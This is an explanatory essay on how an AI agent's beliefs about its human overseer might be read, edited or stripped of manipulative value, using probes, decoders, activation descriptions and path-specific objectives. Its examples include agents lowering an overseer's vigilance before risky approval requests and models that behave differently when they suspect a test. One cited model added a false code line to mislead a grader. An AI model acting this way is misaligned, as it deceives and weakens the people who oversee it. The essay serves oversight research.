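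The overseer's specific consent therefore resolves most of the concern about pauses, counterarguments and honest records of mistakes, but much less of the concern about the agent trying to raise her trust. It also depends on the agent using its estimate only in the ways she has agreed to, which she can't confirm just by asking it.

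## Can an overseer model be inspected or limited?

To confirm this, the overseer would need to see what the agent believes about her and how those beliefs affect its behaviour. Optimists about overseer models assume that engineers can inspect these beliefs or limit how an agent uses them, while pessimists such as Garrabrant doubt it. Most of the disagreement about overseer models is over whether engineers can do this, because the same information can help oversight or harm it.

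A developer can open an agent's written notes about her and correct or delete them. But an agent can also act on beliefs that it hasn't written down. Agents often have information about who the user is. Claude Code, for example, gives the model the email address of the user's account. In *User awareness in frontier models*, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026) gave models the same tasks while changing only the user's identity, using 280 identities that ranged from invented members of the public to athletes and AI researchers. With well-known people in AI, Claude Sonnet 5 was on average 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had just said it would. With one Anthropic researcher, the drop was 5 points, and the model was also 7.3 points less likely to treat her borderline requests as suspicious.

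These effects are small, but they appeared in tasks that had nothing to do with who was asking, and the models rarely mentioned the user's identity in their written reasoning. In a comparison of 24 models, GLM-4.6, an older model, mentioned it in 64% of its reasoning records. The latest GPT and Claude models did so in under 3%, although their behaviour still changed. A developer therefore can't rely on an agent's notes and reasoning to learn what it believes about her, so researchers also look inside the models.

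### How a probe reads a belief

As a language model reads a conversation, it turns the text into long lists of numbers called activations. Each list in Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, has 4,096 numbers. A linear probe is a simple formula that estimates something about the user from such a list:

P(busy) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

Here h is the list of activations, w is the list of their weights, and b is a constant. Researchers record activations from conversations with busy and unhurried users, then adjust w and b until the formula separates the two groups. Suppose there are only two activations, with h = (2, 1), w = (1.5, −1) and b = −0.5. Then w · h + b is 1.5, and the probe's estimate of the chance that the user is busy is 82%.

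A probe can find information that the model never uses. Steering tests whether the model uses it. Researchers average the activations for each group and add the difference between the averages to the model's activations while it works. If the average is (2, 1) for busy users and (0, 1) for unhurried ones, adding (−2, 0) changes h to (0, 1), and the probe's estimate falls to 18%. The arithmetic guarantees that fall, so the test is whether the agent's behavior also changes, for example whether it stops holding its request until after the meeting.

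Chen, Wu and colleagues report in *What Kind of User Are You?* that several open chatbots represent key traits of their users in this linear way. Members of the same group had built a working dashboard for one chatbot, LLaMa2Chat-13B, in 2024. Its probes estimated the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, and the user could see and change these estimates. A version for the billing developer might show that the agent is 90% sure she knows about the rewritten invoices, and she could set that figure to zero.

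She would first need to know whether the display is right. Researchers often train probes on artificial conversations in which the user states a trait or gives a stereotyped hint. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that probes trained this way scored 0.98 or 0.99 on artificial conversations but only about 0.4 on natural ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Probes trained on natural conversations scored about 0.7 on natural ones. A dashboard whose probes were trained on messages like "I'm busy" could therefore miss that a developer is busy when the only sign is shorter replies.

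### When the reading changes but the behaviour doesn't

A dashboard should show what the agent believes about the user, even if the belief is wrong. *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) therefore looks for a "revealed belief" in a model's behaviour. If a user asks where to renew a driving licence and the model suggests an office in Tokyo, it has revealed a belief that the user lives in Japan.

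Choi and colleagues trained a decoder, a copy of the model that takes in activations and answers questions about them in ordinary language. On real conversations, the decoder for Llama-3.1-8B identified the user's gender 61% of the time, compared with 56% when the researchers asked the model directly. It matched the model's revealed belief 73% of the time. With the larger Llama-3.1-70B, the decoder was right 47% of the time, while asking the model worked 26% or 6% of the time, depending on the form of the question. The researchers suggest that asking may become less reliable as models improve.

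None of these accuracies is high, and gender was the only trait for which the researchers could measure revealed beliefs in real conversations. For other traits, every question they tried pushed the model towards particular answers. Their tests also left out what a user has or hasn't seen, which matters more for oversight than the traits they covered, such as country and occupation.

An accurate reading does not guarantee control over the model's behaviour. One version of the decoder read a single middle layer of the model and another read every layer, and they identified traits about equally well. The researchers then adjusted the activations until each decoder's output showed a different trait. The model's behaviour usually changed to match when they used the all-layer decoder, but changed much less with the single-layer one. If a dashboard had the same fault, a developer could try to correct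 the agent's belief about what she has seen and see the display update, but still get the same report from the agent. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) describes a later design from the same laboratory, which compresses the activations first and learns to predict the model's behaviour from the compressed version.

Holmov and colleagues trained reading and editing together. Their method compresses the 4,096 activations into 128 numbers and writes these into a copy of the model that wasn't given the conversation. Training adjusts the compression until the copy answers questions about the user as the original would. The 13 attributes they studied include trust in AI, tolerance of AI errors and emotional states such as stress, which are closer to what an overseer model would contain than age or gender.

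On Llama-3.1-8B, edits made this way changed the model's answer about the chosen attribute 78% of the time, compared with 21% for edits to the original activations. But edits made this way also changed its answers about the other attributes 37% of the time. Trust, error tolerance, a friendly manner and good intentions were especially hard to separate, because the model represented all four along nearly the same direction. A developer who tells the agent she trusts it less might therefore make it treat her as hostile. Changing the model's belief about a user's intentions also changed how often it refused the same request, so someone with access to an overseer model could weaken an agent's safeguards.

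Another weakness is that the method learns from the model's own answers to multiple-choice questions about the user. If an agent had learned to answer such questions falsely, the 128 numbers would reproduce the false answers.

### Translating activity into words

Probes find only the beliefs that researchers think to look for. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a more open-ended method. One copy of a model describes an activation in words, and another tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate rebuilding, so the description has to carry the activation's information.

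These descriptions have exposed beliefs about users and graders that models did not state in their writing. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The descriptions suggested that it had decided the user's first language was Russian, which led the researchers to faulty training data. Claude Mythos Preview was told not to use macros, a kind of reusable code, but it used one anyway and added a line to its program stating that it hadn't. According to the descriptions, the line was a way to mislead a grader, but the model never mentioned this. The billing developer would want to know whether her agent had similar thoughts about her.

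However, the descriptions often contain false details. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text didn't mention. Broad themes were more accurate than details, and claims that recurred over neighbouring words were more likely to be true. So repeated mentions of an inattentive reviewer deserve investigation, but a single mention of a meeting that ends at minute 45 might be invented. Researchers can check claims about a text by reading it, but have no comparable way to check claims about a model's beliefs.

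Anthropic used these descriptions when it audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that the company's interpretability team now focuses on work that could improve safety within about 18 months, including ways to catch misaligned behaviour that models don't put into words. He writes that it has become more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly, partly because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. He also cites OpenAI's report that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

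Reliability is especially important because serious problems are rare. In an invented example, suppose one report in 1,000 is deliberately misleading, and a monitor catches 90% of these but also flags 1% of honest reports. Only about one in twelve flagged reports would be misleading. The monitor would be good for choosing which reports a person investigates, but it would miss a tenth of the misleading ones and couldn't replace human review.

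### Removing the reward for influencing the overseer

If engineers can't reliably read an agent's beliefs about its overseer, they could try to make those beliefs less useful for manipulation. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes training an agent so that it gains nothing from changing "delicate" parts of the world, meaning those that are easy to manipulate and hard to write a good reward for. Its examples include people's political beliefs, and the developer's vigilance would also qualify.

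A simplified causal diagram of the billing case has two paths from what the agent does to its reward:

agent's action → state of the database → approval → reward

agent's action → developer's vigilance → approval → reward

An ordinary agent benefits from both paths. A path-specific objective removes the arrow from the agent's action to the developer's vigilance when it calculates the reward:

value of an action = reward if the agent takes it, with her vigilance as it would have been after a default action

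The agent can still observe how vigilant she is and respond to it. Suppose getting approval for the deletion is worth 10. She approves 70% of such requests when she is vigilant, and 95% after clicking through a run of trivial ones. Sending the trivial requests costs the agent 1, and the default is to ask plainly. (These numbers are also invented.)

| Action | Value under an ordinary objective | Value under the path-specific objective |
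|---|---|---|
| Ask plainly | 7 | 7 |
| Send trivial requests first, then ask | 8.5 | 6 |

The ordinary agent makes the overseer less vigilant before asking for her approval, while the path-specific agent just asks, because it isn't rewarded for approvals gained by lowering her vigilance.

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the idea with an agent rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. A long path earns 1 point. A short path would earn 10, but a person blocks it, and the agent could push the person into a river. The path-specific objective values the short path as if the person were still there, so the agent takes the long one. But if the person falls in by accident, the agent takes the short path.

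The accident has a worrying parallel in oversight, because the objective removes the agent's reward for distracting the developer but not its reward for asking when she is already distracted. If she is in her meeting and would approve 95% of requests, asking now is worth 9.5 points and waiting until she is vigilant is worth 7, so the agent asks now. To prevent this, engineers would also have to change the reward itself, for instance by subtracting points when a later review finds that she should have refused.

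Engineers would also struggle to decide which parts of the overseer's mind to treat as delicate. An honest report works by changing her beliefs. If those beliefs are delicate, the agent gains nothing from telling her about the invoices. Hudson's transformed goal also gives it no incentive to tell her. Engineers might protect only her trust and vigilance, but news of a mistake changes those too.

The method also assumes what Farquhar and colleagues call stability, meaning that effects the agent has no incentive to cause are unlikely to do harm. Vigilance may not meet this condition, because people can check an agent less as it becomes more reliable, even if the agent gains nothing from the reduced checking. The researchers demonstrated the problem in a simulated recommendation system, where users became more interested in whatever they saw. The path-specific objective slowed the drift in users'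 preferences without a meaningful loss of accuracy, but it didn't stop the drift. Preferences drifted somewhat even when the recommendations were random.

Engineers would need to draw the right causal diagram, observe at least part of the overseer's state, and estimate what that state would have been if the agent had acted differently. For that estimate, they could simulate a trusted default policy, use a rule for how the state normally changes, or assume that it stays the same. Over more than one step, experiments alone can't identify these effects, so the estimates depend on a simulation or further assumptions. Building an accurate simulation is manageable for a small simulated world like the ones the researchers used, but it would be much harder for a developer's trust during an hour of work.

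### What a partial overseer model could contain

An agent doesn't need a complete model of its overseer. The table compares six things the agent could hold and shows whether the overseer could see or edit each one.

| What the agent holds | Benefit for oversight | Possible misuse | Can the overseer see or edit it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload | Requests arrive when she has time to check them | Risky requests arrive when she doesn't | Both, if it comes from her calendar or a status she sets; readings of stress from activations are less reliable |
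| Likely interventions | The agent pauses before steps she tends to stop | It learns which steps nobody checks | She can see the predictions, and can list steps that always need approval |
| Current intention | The agent can work out what "leave the invoices alone" requires | It passes off its own choice as hers | Both, as a short statement that she can correct |
| Beliefs | Reports start with what she hasn't seen | Reports omit what she wouldn't miss | Both, for a log of what she has seen; beliefs the agent hasn't written down are much harder |
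| Trust | The agent suggests more checks when she relies on it too much | It builds up trust before a risky request | She can see an estimate, but if she over-trusts the agent she may not correct it |
| Susceptibilities | Little, apart from warnings she has asked for | It picks the arguments she is worst at resisting | She can delete notes about herself, but not what the agent learned about people in training |

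A statement of the overseer's intention and a log of what she has seen seem to be the best records for an agent to keep. They help the agent report problems and carry out corrections, and she can check them against what she remembers. The case for keeping predictions of when she will intervene is weaker, since the predictor described earlier missed most of people's interventions. An agent should normally not keep a record of her susceptibilities, because it has so little benefit.

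Choi and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb for the cases in between, that behaviour that adapts to a user is probably legitimate if she would endorse it when fully informed. The developer would endorse an agent holding a request until her meeting ends, but not deliberately sending it during the meeting. To apply the rule, she still needs some evidence of how the agent uses what it knows.

### Does a workload model stay limited to workload?

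An employer may tell an agent about a developer's workload only to help it decide when to interrupt her, but the agent can also use that information to estimate her susceptibility. Unlike Yudkowsky's behaviorist genie, a language model trained on human writing has already learned a lot about how busy people behave. Suppose it predicts that attentive reviewers catch half of all mistakes and people in meetings catch 1%. Once it learns that the developer is in a meeting, it can infer that she will almost certainly miss a mistake.

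Withholding other facts may not prevent such inferences. *Language Models Model Us* warns that models can quickly infer personal traits from what people write, and that a strong model of the listener is important for sustaining a sophisticated deception. Zhong and colleagues note that an agent may also identify its user from personal files or the settings of Git, the program that tracks changes to code.

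Engineers could try to remove the knowledge from the model instead. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested methods meant to make models forget hazardous cybersecurity facts and found that most appeared to hide the facts without removing them. Knowledge of people is probably even harder to remove, because a model needs much of it to understand instructions. Edits to one attribute can also change others. Together, these problems are good reason to doubt that a language model's knowledge of its overseer would stay limited to her workload.

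A separate program would be much easier to limit. The scheduling program suggested earlier has no general knowledge of people, so it can't infer anything from her calendar except when she is busy. It would still reveal a little to the agent, which could guess from a long wait that she is busy. Releasing requests at fixed times would make the delays less informative, though some requests would wait longer than necessary.

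Engineers could also look for misuse without reading activations, by adapting the method of Zhong and colleagues. They would run the same migration many times and change only whether the agent can find out that the developer is in a meeting. The agent's request can acceptably be later or shorter when she is busy, but it should still mention the rewritten invoices. If 95% of requests mention them when she is free and only 80% do when she is busy, the agent is using her workload to decide what to disclose as well as when to ask.

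An agent that recognises the test might behave better than usual. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found signs in Claude Opus 4.6's activations that it suspected it was being tested, even when it didn't say so. More realistic scenarios reduced these signs, so the engineers would do best to copy real migrations and calendars as closely as they can.
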